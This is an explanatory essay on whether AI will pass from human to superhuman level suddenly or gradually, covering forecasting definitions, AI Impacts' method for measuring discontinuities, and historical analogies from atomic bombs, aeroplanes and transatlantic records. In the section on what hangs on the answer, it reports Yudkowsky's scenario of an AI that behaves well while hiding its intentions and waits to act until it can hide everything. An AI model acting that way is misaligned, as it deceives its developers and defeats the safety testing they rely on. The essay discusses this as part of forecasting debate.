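# Whether AI will pass from human level to superhuman suddenly or gradually

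## What would count as a jump in AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forecasters have argued about how it will happen since at least 2008. Some expect a jump, in which one advance, or a few in quick succession, takes AI from well below human level to well above it. Others expect steady improvement, with each system somewhat better than the last. Both sides have cited historical examples, especially atomic bombs, aircraft and the rise of human intelligence.

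Part of the disagreement is about words. "Fast", "sudden" and "human-level" each have several meanings in this literature, so two people who expect the same events can describe them in opposite terms.

### Human level and beyond

Human-level AI does a stated range of intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superhuman AI is clearly better than the best people at a stated range of work. Both definitions must state the range because AI's abilities are uneven. A chess program, for example, may beat every living player and be unable to write a letter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists some of AI's recent feats, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It also acknowledges that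 many cognitive tasks may still need people.

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is human-level AI with a very wide range of abilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Other definitions differ, and the choice of definition greatly affects the forecast dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report discusses, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

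The upper end of takeoff is defined just as loosely. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The researcher Tom Davidson uses the word for AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The choice of definition alone can lengthen or shorten the takeoff period. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind, which makes the remaining distance to superintelligence look longer.

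### Trend, speed and date

A discontinuity, or jump, is an advance well above what past progress on the same measure predicted. Progress that stays near its earlier trend is continuous, or smooth, even if it is very fast. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point on it is much higher than the points a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, which Alexander was explaining, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Superintelligence follows within another one to twelve months. People for years called this kind of view "slow takeoff" because it doesn't require a discontinuity, even though the progress it predicts is fast.

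A large jump can also go almost unnoticed outside its field. If a field usually advances one point a decade and then gains three points in a single year, it has made 30 years of progress in one year, which is a jump of 29 years.

Sarma and colleagues note that the early arrival of AGI would not imply discontinuous progress. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI within a few years but expect it to change the physical world slowly.

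Whether AI progress counts as a jump depends on what it is measured against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not leap while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This measures progress relative to inputs rather than over time. If AI systems took over AI research, both inputs and capabilities could multiply within a year, and progress would still be continuous in this sense.

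### Sizing a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the most explicit way of measuring a jump. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the past rate. Suppose scores on an AI test have risen by 5 points a year, and the best system a year ago scored 50. A score of 55 would now be on trend. If a new system scores 90, it is 35 points above trend, which makes it a seven-year jump.

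AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the same figure by a different calculation. The release gained 40 points on its predecessor, or eight years of progress, in one year, so the jump is seven years. In the group's own example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year stands at 600 and reaches 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. Because the method subtracts the time elapsed, catching up after a pause does not count. If the test scores had stood still for eight years and then gained 40 points at once, the jump would be zero.

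AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies, calls a discontinuity "moderate" if it is worth at least ten years of progress and "large" if it is worth at least a hundred. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. The seven-year jump above would be too small to count as moderate, as would an actual jump of a little over five years that AI Impacts identifies in computer chess in 2007.

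Ten years' worth of progress at once is a strict standard for a jump in AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. On a measure that tracks effective compute, a jump of only two years would therefore equal the progress that normally takes a hundredfold increase. So the absence of a ten-year jump in AI is only weak evidence about whether AI could surprise people.

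The method also depends on judgement, since someone has to decide what the past trend was. Suppose a score runs 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 over five successive years and reaches 160 in the sixth. The sixth score is exactly on trend if the trend is yearly doubling. But a straight line from the first score to the fifth rises by just under 19 points a year, and the sixth score is more than three years ahead of that line.

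### Things that start from zero

The size of a jump cannot be usefully expressed in years of progress at the previous rate when the measure starts at zero. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. The number of Xootrs had been zero for all of history, so the first one represented infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts therefore treats first appearances separately, and it does not look for a jump at any data point with fewer than two predecessors, because such a point has no earlier trend to depart from.

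The first AGI will take the number of AGIs from zero to one, but the first scooter did the same for scooters. A jump is more interesting if it also appears in a broader measure that has a history. AI Impacts suggests the ability to turn resources into profit, which should jump too if the first AGI has some new trait that could revolutionise the economy. The group concedes that researchers may have systematically failed to examine very broad measures at the moments when very unusual technologies affected them. This possible gap matters for the atomic bomb and the aeroplane, which were firsts of their kind and are favourite examples of people who expect a jump.

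### One curve, two answers

The choice of measure alone can determine whether progress counts as a jump. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines an AI whose effective "IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while its makers can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. When it rises from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark. The rise from 66 to 200, which begins less than two and a half years later, changes everything in society.

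This AI's growth per year never jumps, but its effect on society does, because the AI does almost nothing until it crosses a threshold and then does everything. A threshold is a value of some input at which an output changes sharply even though the input changes slowly. Here, the AI becomes able to do what people do somewhere between 66 and 200. Alexander adds that people may identify the right measure only afterwards, so progress that looks smooth in retrospect can still surprise people who were tracking a different measure at the time.

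*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation of Davidson's framework, distinguishes how quickly AI improves around human level from how quickly its impact on the world grows. AI Impacts' method can measure the size of a jump in either, given a suitable series of numbers. Two other well-known measures cover only impact.

### Measuring by world output

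Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend), proposed a test based on the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano claims that the economy will pass through the first of these rates before it reaches the second.

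A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first break of its kind in about five thousand years. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

A "slow" takeoff can still be very abrupt. A calculation in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that AI's output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI's output grows from about 1% of human output to 100%, which, together with ordinary growth in human output, is enough to double total output once. The scenario therefore narrowly counts as a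 slow takeoff, even though AI goes from about 1% to three-quarters of all production in five years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the sudden view, rejects economic growth as a measure. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate, he expects growth to stay near its present rate until an AI abruptly ends the world. He argues that world output tends to return to its trend and that regulation delays useful inventions. For example, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes to approval. On that view, AI could improve smoothly for years without a visible effect on output. A related worry appears in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. If output doubled in 15 years and then again in 7, an observer would recognise a new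 mode of growth only at the end of the second doubling, which might be after the point of no return.

These objections make world output less useful as a warning sign, but they matter less when it is used to state a disagreement, because both men can say in advance how they expect the figures to change.

### Measuring by physical technology

Cotra's yardstick, published in February 2026, is the speed of progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of the past twenty years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace each calendar year would bring.

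On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research improves its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman, within months, while physical technology barely changes. Afterwards, inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, a similar feedback loop depends on factories, chips and robots, so the world becomes unrecognisable over some years and people see physical signs of it beforehand. Cotra thinks most sceptics hold a third position, that there will be no takeoff and automated science will only make research modestly faster or keep it from slowing down.

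Cotra's unit is easy to confuse with AI Impacts' because both count years of past progress. AI Impacts counts how many years of progress a single advance skips, while Cotra counts how many past years' worth of progress happen in each new year. Her number could become very high even if progress were perfectly smooth, so it measures speed but not continuity. Her measure is practical in that it doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, but nobody can apply it until AI has automated the work in question.

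### Who has argued what

The dispute took its present shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, aiming to use better tools to make still better ones. The team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that human-like AI would reach superintelligence in between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

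Christiano took over the gradualist case in a 2018 essay, arguing that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. When he and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact, and gave chimpanzees as an example. Christiano said they mainly disagreed about what happens before superintelligence exists. By Alexander's account, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so even the leading gradualist of the time thought a jump likely enough to plan for. AI Impacts was more sceptical. It found no argument that raised the odds of a large jump much above the very low rate for technologies in general, though it called the question open. Genewein and colleagues, writing in 2026, suggest that AI progress may be better described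 as a series of transformative changes than as one great step at AGI.

### What hangs on the answer

The speed of takeoff most obviously affects how much warning people get. Alexander writes that in a sudden takeoff, the conventional view shortly before transformative AI arrived would still be that it was thirty years away. A gradual takeoff would make the danger obvious while governments could still act. Yudkowsky doubts that they would act well, citing the response to Covid, a fairly predictable crisis during which regulators kept to their usual pace. Steep but smooth progress also leaves little time to respond. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions. They recommend monitoring that can both extrapolate trends and detect breaks in them.

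How much people can learn from weaker systems also depends on the shape of progress. If progress is roughly continuous, developers can test safety methods on each generation of AI and correct them before the next. After a jump, the methods would have to work the first time on a system unlike any tested before. Yudkowsky also doubts that gradual gains in ability would make such tests reliable. An AI that could hide 95% of what its actions mean would have reason to behave well and wait to act until it was certain of hiding everything. A small gain in ability could then produce a large change in conduct, and developers would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the earlier system's good behaviour.

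One developer or country could also gain a decisive lead, enough to impose its will on everyone else. AI Impacts holds that this arguably requires a large discontinuity. Cotra's reasoning suggests that fast progress would be enough without one. If AI compresses centuries of weapons research into months, a rival six months behind would be centuries behind in weapons, even if both were on the same smooth curve. Alexander concludes from the dispute that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should try to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies as new systems appear.

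## Why was the atomic bomb a jump, and was the aeroplane one?

The first atomic bombs, in 1945, were thousands of times as powerful for their weight as any earlier explosive. The first powered aeroplane, in 1903, covered 120 feet on its first flight, and people had already flown further in gliders. Each machine had to cross a physical threshold before it worked at all, but only the bomb greatly outperformed its predecessors as soon as it worked.

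### Two jumps in one weapon

Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes two jumps that discussions of the bomb often treat as one. The first is in the technology. Explosives improved very slowly for a thousand years and then enormously within a few years. The second happens inside a single device. A pile of uranium does almost nothing until it reaches a certain size, beyond which a chain reaction can grow much faster than people can assemble the material.

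Older explosives also burn by chain reaction, so the chain reaction can't be what set the atomic bomb apart from TNT. People who compare the bomb to self-improving AI usually mean the chain reaction, but readers can easily remember the jump in explosive power instead.

### The energy gap

A chemical explosive releases energy when its atoms rearrange into new molecules. In fission, a heavy nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits in two, and the energy comes from the much stronger force that binds the nucleus. The energy of a chemical bond is a few electronvolts, the unit physicists use for single reactions. A whole molecule of TNT releases about 11 electronvolts, while one fission releases about 200 million. A TNT molecule and a uranium-235 atom weigh almost the same, so uranium holds nearly 18 million times as much energy as an equal weight of TNT.

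Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compares the energy stored in various materials. Some of the figures are:

| Material | Type of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Petrol | Chemical | 44.4 |
| Compressed hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | Nuclear decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium | Nuclear fission | 80,620,000 |

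Nothing on the list falls between hydrogen and tritium, a gap of more than a thousandfold. Tritium on its own is no use as an explosive, because it releases its energy over years. Chemists could therefore improve explosives for centuries without coming anywhere near fission, as they had no intermediate kind of reaction to find.

The history of explosives has the same gap. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that would do the same work as one unit of the explosive. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years and then reached about 4,500 in 1945. By 1960 it was 5 million.

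AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A rough check gives a similar figure of about 5,600 years, since going from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years means doubling every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings. AI Impacts still got more than 3,000 years when it used a straight-line trend, or an exponential one that left out the earliest gunpowder.

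The first bombs used their fuel very inefficiently. A 20-kiloton bomb with a relative effectiveness of 4,500 weighs about 4.4 tonnes, but all its energy comes from the fission of little more than one kilogram of uranium or plutonium. The rest of the weight is casing, conventional explosive and fuel that never splits. Per kilogram, the bomb released about one four-thousandth of the energy that complete fission would give. Fission releases so much more energy than chemical explosives that even a crude first bomb was far more powerful than the same weight of TNT.

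The atomic bomb may not have been a jump in explosive energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that the energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 as TNT and $5,600 as ammonium nitrate. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. These figures are weak, partly because the prices for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search harder for small improvements in them. But air forces also had to carry the explosive. One aircraft could carry the atomic bomb, while 20,000 tons of TNT would have filled thousands.

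### Critical mass

A fission also releases neutrons, each of which may cause another fission. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. Enrico Fermi assumed 2.2 neutrons per fission in his report on the first reactor, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). At that rate, the reaction sustains itself if about 45% of the neutrons split another nucleus. The rest escape through the surface, or nuclei absorb them without splitting.

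The size of the pile matters because neutrons arise throughout its volume but escape only through its surface. Doubling the radius of a ball of uranium gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and k rises. The critical mass is the amount at which k reaches 1. Conventional explosives have no critical mass. A tiny quantity of TNT burns as readily as a larger one, according to a history of the Los Alamos laboratory on the website Atomic Archive.

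If a reaction starts with N neutrons, it has N × k after one generation, N × k² after two and N × kⁿ after n. Over 10,000 generations:

- With k = 0.999, about 0.005% of the original number remain.
- With k = 1.001, the number has grown about 22,000-fold.

The 0.2% difference between the two values of k changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million. A small change in the amount, purity or shape of the uranium can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

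However, there are warning signs before the threshold. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and each starts a short chain even when k is below 1. The chain contains 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999.

Fermi's team relied on this in the autumn of 1942 as it built Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, out of layers of graphite and uranium. Every night the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. The foil gave 42 counts a minute when the pile had 15 layers, 470 at 36 layers, 4,400 at 51 and 12,400 at 54. Someone watching only these counts would have seen a slow rise turn into a very rapid one.

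The team also tracked a second number, the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count. In theory, this number would reach zero exactly when k reached 1. It fell steadily, from 390 at the 15th layer to 149 at the 36th and 9.5 at the 54th, and extending the curve gave zero at about the 56th. The team stopped at the 57th. The threshold was still sharp, but the physicists could predict it because they knew from theory what to plot.

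They saw the same pattern on 2 December, when they pulled out the last control rod in stages. The control rods held cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. After each of the early withdrawals, the count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted (Atomic Archive, *Assembly for the Test*). Before the final withdrawal, Fermi said that this time the trace would "not level off" (Atomic Archive, *Time Out for Lunch*).

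### Minutes in a reactor, a microsecond in a bomb

The reaction in Chicago grew slowly after it crossed the threshold. Fermi reports that with all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the reaction doubled roughly once a minute. The team let it reach about half a watt on the first day and 200 watts ten days later. They went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

By the law for k, a reaction at k = 1.0006 doubles in about 1,155 generations. If doubling takes a minute, an average generation lasts about a twentieth of a second. But most neutrons in a graphite pile cause another fission or disappear within about a thousandth of a second. If those had been the only neutrons, the reaction would have doubled about once a second.

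Delayed neutrons account for the difference. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission come from the fragments several seconds or more after the split, which greatly lengthens the average time between generations of neutrons. Because k exceeded 1 by only 0.06%, the reaction could not grow without these delayed neutrons, and they made the pile easy to control. Fermi found that with one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the reaction took hours to change much.

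The first run lasted 4.5 minutes according to Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015), but 28 minutes according to OSTI's *CP-1 Critical*, a US government history. Doubling every minute for 28 minutes would have increased the reaction by a factor of about 270 million, far too much for a run that ended at half a watt. If the longer figure is right, the reaction must have grown much more slowly for most of that time.

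There is a second threshold when k is about 0.65% above 1. Beyond it, the immediate neutrons can keep the reaction growing without the delayed ones. According to *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a declassified report from the early years of reactor work, the reaction then doubles in a small fraction of a second and becomes explosive.

A bomb goes far past this second threshold, and its generations are much shorter. It contains no graphite to slow the neutrons, so they travel at more than 10,000 kilometres a second and cause the next fission within about a hundred-millionth of a second. If each fission causes two more, splitting a kilogram of uranium takes about 81 doublings, which last 0.8 microseconds in total. The last seven generations release more than 99% of the energy. The same formula, N × kⁿ, describes both the pile and the bomb, which differ in how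 far k exceeds 1 and how long each generation lasts.

None of this explains why the jump from TNT was so large. Fewer than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear explosion. Grace notes that even if bombs had improved gradually over that period, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

### Why no feeble bomb came first

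New technologies often begin only slightly better than the old ones. Grace observes that the first turbojet cars to beat piston-engined cars were not much faster, but they kept improving at a steeper rate. Grace argues that critical mass prevented nuclear bombs from starting the same way, with a device no stronger than TNT. A bomb with too little uranium, or one that lets too many neutrons escape, produces no nuclear explosion at all rather than a weak one.

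A commenter on the post disagreed. Low-quality plutonium can start its chain reaction too early and blow itself apart with a yield below a kiloton, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a weapon that yielded about 10 tons of TNT. Someone else replied that such weapons are still far more powerful for their weight than chemical explosives, and that what matters is whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build.

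A weak atomic bomb was possible, but it probably would not have been worth building first. Enriching uranium accounted for about half the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. A country needs a large amount of scarce material, called the critical mass, before it can produce any nuclear explosion, and by then it has most of what it needs for a strong one.

Money and the war affected the timing. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far more than had been spent on explosives research before. Physicists mostly came to think such a bomb plausible from about 1939, just as the largest war in history began, and the United States was soon willing to pay to get it quickly. Grace, who calls these explanations speculative, argues that a world which spent a little on nuclear weapons every year for centuries would still have gone straight from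 no bombs to powerful ones. If so, the spending only made the jump happen sooner.

### How physicists predicted the bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*. He reasoned that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would multiply, but he did not know which element would do this.

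The answer came five years later. Reed (2025) recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* how the chemist Otto Hahn sent his puzzling results with uranium to the physicist Lise Meitner. During the Christmas holidays of 1938, she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split.

Physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear reaction without building anything. When the products weigh less than the ingredients, the missing mass m has become energy equal to mc². Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, gives lithium as an example. A lithium atom and a hydrogen atom together weigh 8.0241 units, and the two helium atoms they form weigh 8.0056. The missing 0.0185 units correspond to 17 million electronvolts, and experimenters measured about 8.5 million in each helium atom. Meitner and Frisch used the same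 reasoning to calculate that uranium releases about 200 million electronvolts per fission.

So physicists knew how much energy fission releases more than six years before the first bomb, but they did not yet know whether a practical quantity of uranium could explode. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* describes arguments based on natural uranium that "seemed to exclude" such an explosion.

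Rudolf Peierls published a formula for critical mass in 1939, without putting any numbers into it. In early 1940 Frisch, who was working with him in Birmingham, asked what would happen with a large lump of pure uranium-235, the isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. They estimated the quantities in the formula and got a critical mass of about 600 grams.

The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, nearly 80 times their estimate. Reed traces the error to their overestimate of the fission cross-section, which measures how large a target a nucleus presents to a neutron. This led them to think a neutron would travel a much shorter distance before splitting a nucleus. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a roughly fourfold error in distance became a nearly 80-fold error in mass. They also underestimated the bomb's power, predicting an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite. The bombs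 of 1945 were well over ten times stronger.

Neither mistake changed the conclusion that an aircraft could carry a bomb able to destroy a city centre. In his longer study of the physics, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed judges their analysis fundamentally sound. Someone extending the trend in chemical explosives in 1940 would have predicted a best explosive about twice as strong as TNT, and would have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 within five years. Frisch and Peierls wrote that "nobody has ever yet built a super bomb", but they got much closer by measuring and calculating.

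Their method worked only because the basic discovery had already happened. Before 1938 nobody knew that uranium could split, so a careful physicist had no good reason to expect a bomb within a decade.

### What an aeroplane needs in order to fly

An aeroplane flies level at a steady speed when its lift equals its weight and its thrust equals its drag. With more lift than weight it starts to climb, and with less it sinks. The lift is

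L = ½ ρ v² S C,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wings and C a number that depends on their shape and angle. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a wing at half the speed gives a quarter of the lift. Every aeroplane therefore has a minimum flying speed, and its engine must be strong enough to overcome drag at that speed. This is a real threshold. A machine with slightly too little power stays on the ground.

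Beyond the threshold, though, an aeroplane has nothing like a chain reaction. A pile with k a tenth of a percent above 1 multiplies its neutrons 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. An aeroplane with a tenth of a percent more lift than weight begins to rise gently, and the extra lift does not produce more lift.

Making aeroplanes fly faster or further took better engines, lighter structures, more fuel and better control, and each improvement gave a limited gain. Speed was especially hard to increase because, at high speeds, drag grows roughly with the square of the speed and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. Doubling the speed therefore takes about eight times the power. Flight also relied on an existing source of energy, the petrol that fuelled Orville and Wilbur Wright's engine.

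On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds and the last 852 feet in 59 seconds. Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, had glided about that far in the 1890s. The Wrights' best flight of November 1904 covered about 2¾ miles, and in October 1905 they flew 24 miles in under 40 minutes. At the end of 1908 Wilbur flew about 77 miles.

The record distance for powered flight grew about 150-fold in less than two years, from 1903 to 1905. But it started at a few hundred feet, and the machines built along the way were each of little practical use. Powered flight had no earlier trend to jump from, but gliders had already set a trend in distance flown, and the first day of powered flight brought almost no advance on it.

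Speed also rose without a large break. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until the mid-1950s. The only jump of more than ten years' progress came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record by 19 years' worth. The record then rose by 129 miles an hour a year until 1965.

The aeroplane took even longer to affect ordinary life. The first scheduled flight with a paying passenger was a short trip across a bay in Florida on 1 January 1914, according to the transport geographers Bowen and Rodrigue. The Saturday Evening Post's *Now Boarding* (2026) reports that air travel took more than two decades to become mainstream after regular passenger services began. Air & Space's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates the start of mass air travel across the Atlantic to a 1945 flight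 with 12 passengers. In 1950, 312,000 people crossed by air.

### Why crossing the Atlantic was different

The aeroplane produced one very large jump, in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop transatlantic flight, taking a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts this increase at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, which implies that ships had been gaining a little under a quarter of a knot a year.

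Aeroplanes suddenly became eligible for the Atlantic speed record in 1919 because they could now fly about 1,600 miles without landing, not because they had suddenly become fast. Until then, the fastest ship held the record, however fast aeroplanes were.

Grace compares the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane, which flew at up to 30 miles an hour, with the record liner of 1909, which averaged roughly the same speed. If the aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean, it would have reached that speed only about six years before ships did. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time aeroplanes had the range, they had been getting faster for 16 years, and all of that progress showed up in the transatlantic speed record in one day.

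Smooth improvements in speed and range had combined to produce a jump in a third measure. Later transatlantic records support this explanation. Once aeroplanes were competing with other aeroplanes, the largest jump in passenger speed was worth 25 years of progress, for the Lockheed Constellation airliner in 1945. The jump for the supersonic Concorde in 1973 was worth 19 years.

The pattern recurred in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the R-7 raised the record speed for sending a weapon across the Atlantic to about 10,000 knots, a jump of around 500 years. By Grace's figures, the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

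Physics largely determined the size of the missile's jump in speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when its engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees lands at a distance of v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,650 miles, about the shortest distance across the Atlantic, it must start at about 5.1 kilometres a second, which gives it a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. AI Impacts calculates that a missile slow enough to avoid a jump of a hundred years' progress would have landed within 300 kilometres.

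By then, the range of rockets had been growing for years. The German V-2 of 1944 could fly about 320 kilometres, and the Soviet R-5 of 1953 about 1,200. No rocket could yet cross the ocean, so none appeared in the record of crossings. Grace notes that a jump was not inevitable, since aeroplanes might have reached missile speeds first. But rockets were gaining on them, and anyone who compared the two trends and knew the link between range and speed could have predicted a jump of about the right size. The record of past crossings, in which no speed had passed a few hundred knots, showed no sign of the jump.

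## How often have technologies improved in jumps?

The ten clearest large jumps that AI Impacts found in the history of technology include the atomic bomb, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile. The group collected such cases to estimate a base rate, or how often technologies have improved in large jumps. Forecasters could start from that rate and adjust it for whatever is special about AI.

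### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers first listed inventions that might have been abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They drew on their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others, for which they offered a bounty in 2015. For each invention they chose one or more measures, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, favouring those with good historical data. They compared each new data point with the earlier trend, which they extended as a straight line or an exponential curve. Where a trend bent sharply, they could start a new one at the bend.

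Large jumps are those worth at least 100 years of progress, and the researchers judged by eye which jumps were robust. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, with these results:

| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

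Almost two-thirds of the large jumps failed the robustness test, often because the earlier data were noisy or sparse. For example, the figures for book production before 1800 are 50 or 100 years apart, so a point a century ahead of the trend isn't very surprising.

The 14 large and robust jumps came from ten events, because one event can break records on several measures:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
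|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
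| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power for weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Grace expects the data to contain many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

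### A pyramid, a cable and a ceramic

The world's tallest structures took about 7,000 years to grow from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser, the earliest colossal stone building in Egypt, then reached 62.5 metres. At the old rate of compound growth, that increase would have taken about 11,500 years. Grace suspects that the 13-metre figure leaves out a temple on top of the earlier record-holder that roughly doubled its height. Counting the temple would raise the earlier record to 26 metres, but the jump to 62.5 metres would still equal about 3,700 years of growth.

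Four more record-breaking pyramids followed within about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres tall. Grace therefore thinks the underlying event was a change in the rate of growth, which started with Djoser's pyramid. The new rate didn't last, and nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 brought a sudden improvement for a different reason. Telegraphs already worked on land, but a cable across the Atlantic could carry no messages until it reached the other side. Until then, the fastest way to send a message was by ship, which took about nine days. The first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, the 140-character message that AI Impacts used as its standard would have taken about four hours. The cable failed after about a month. Aeroplanes and missiles later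 entered the Atlantic speed records in the same way, once they could cross the whole ocean.

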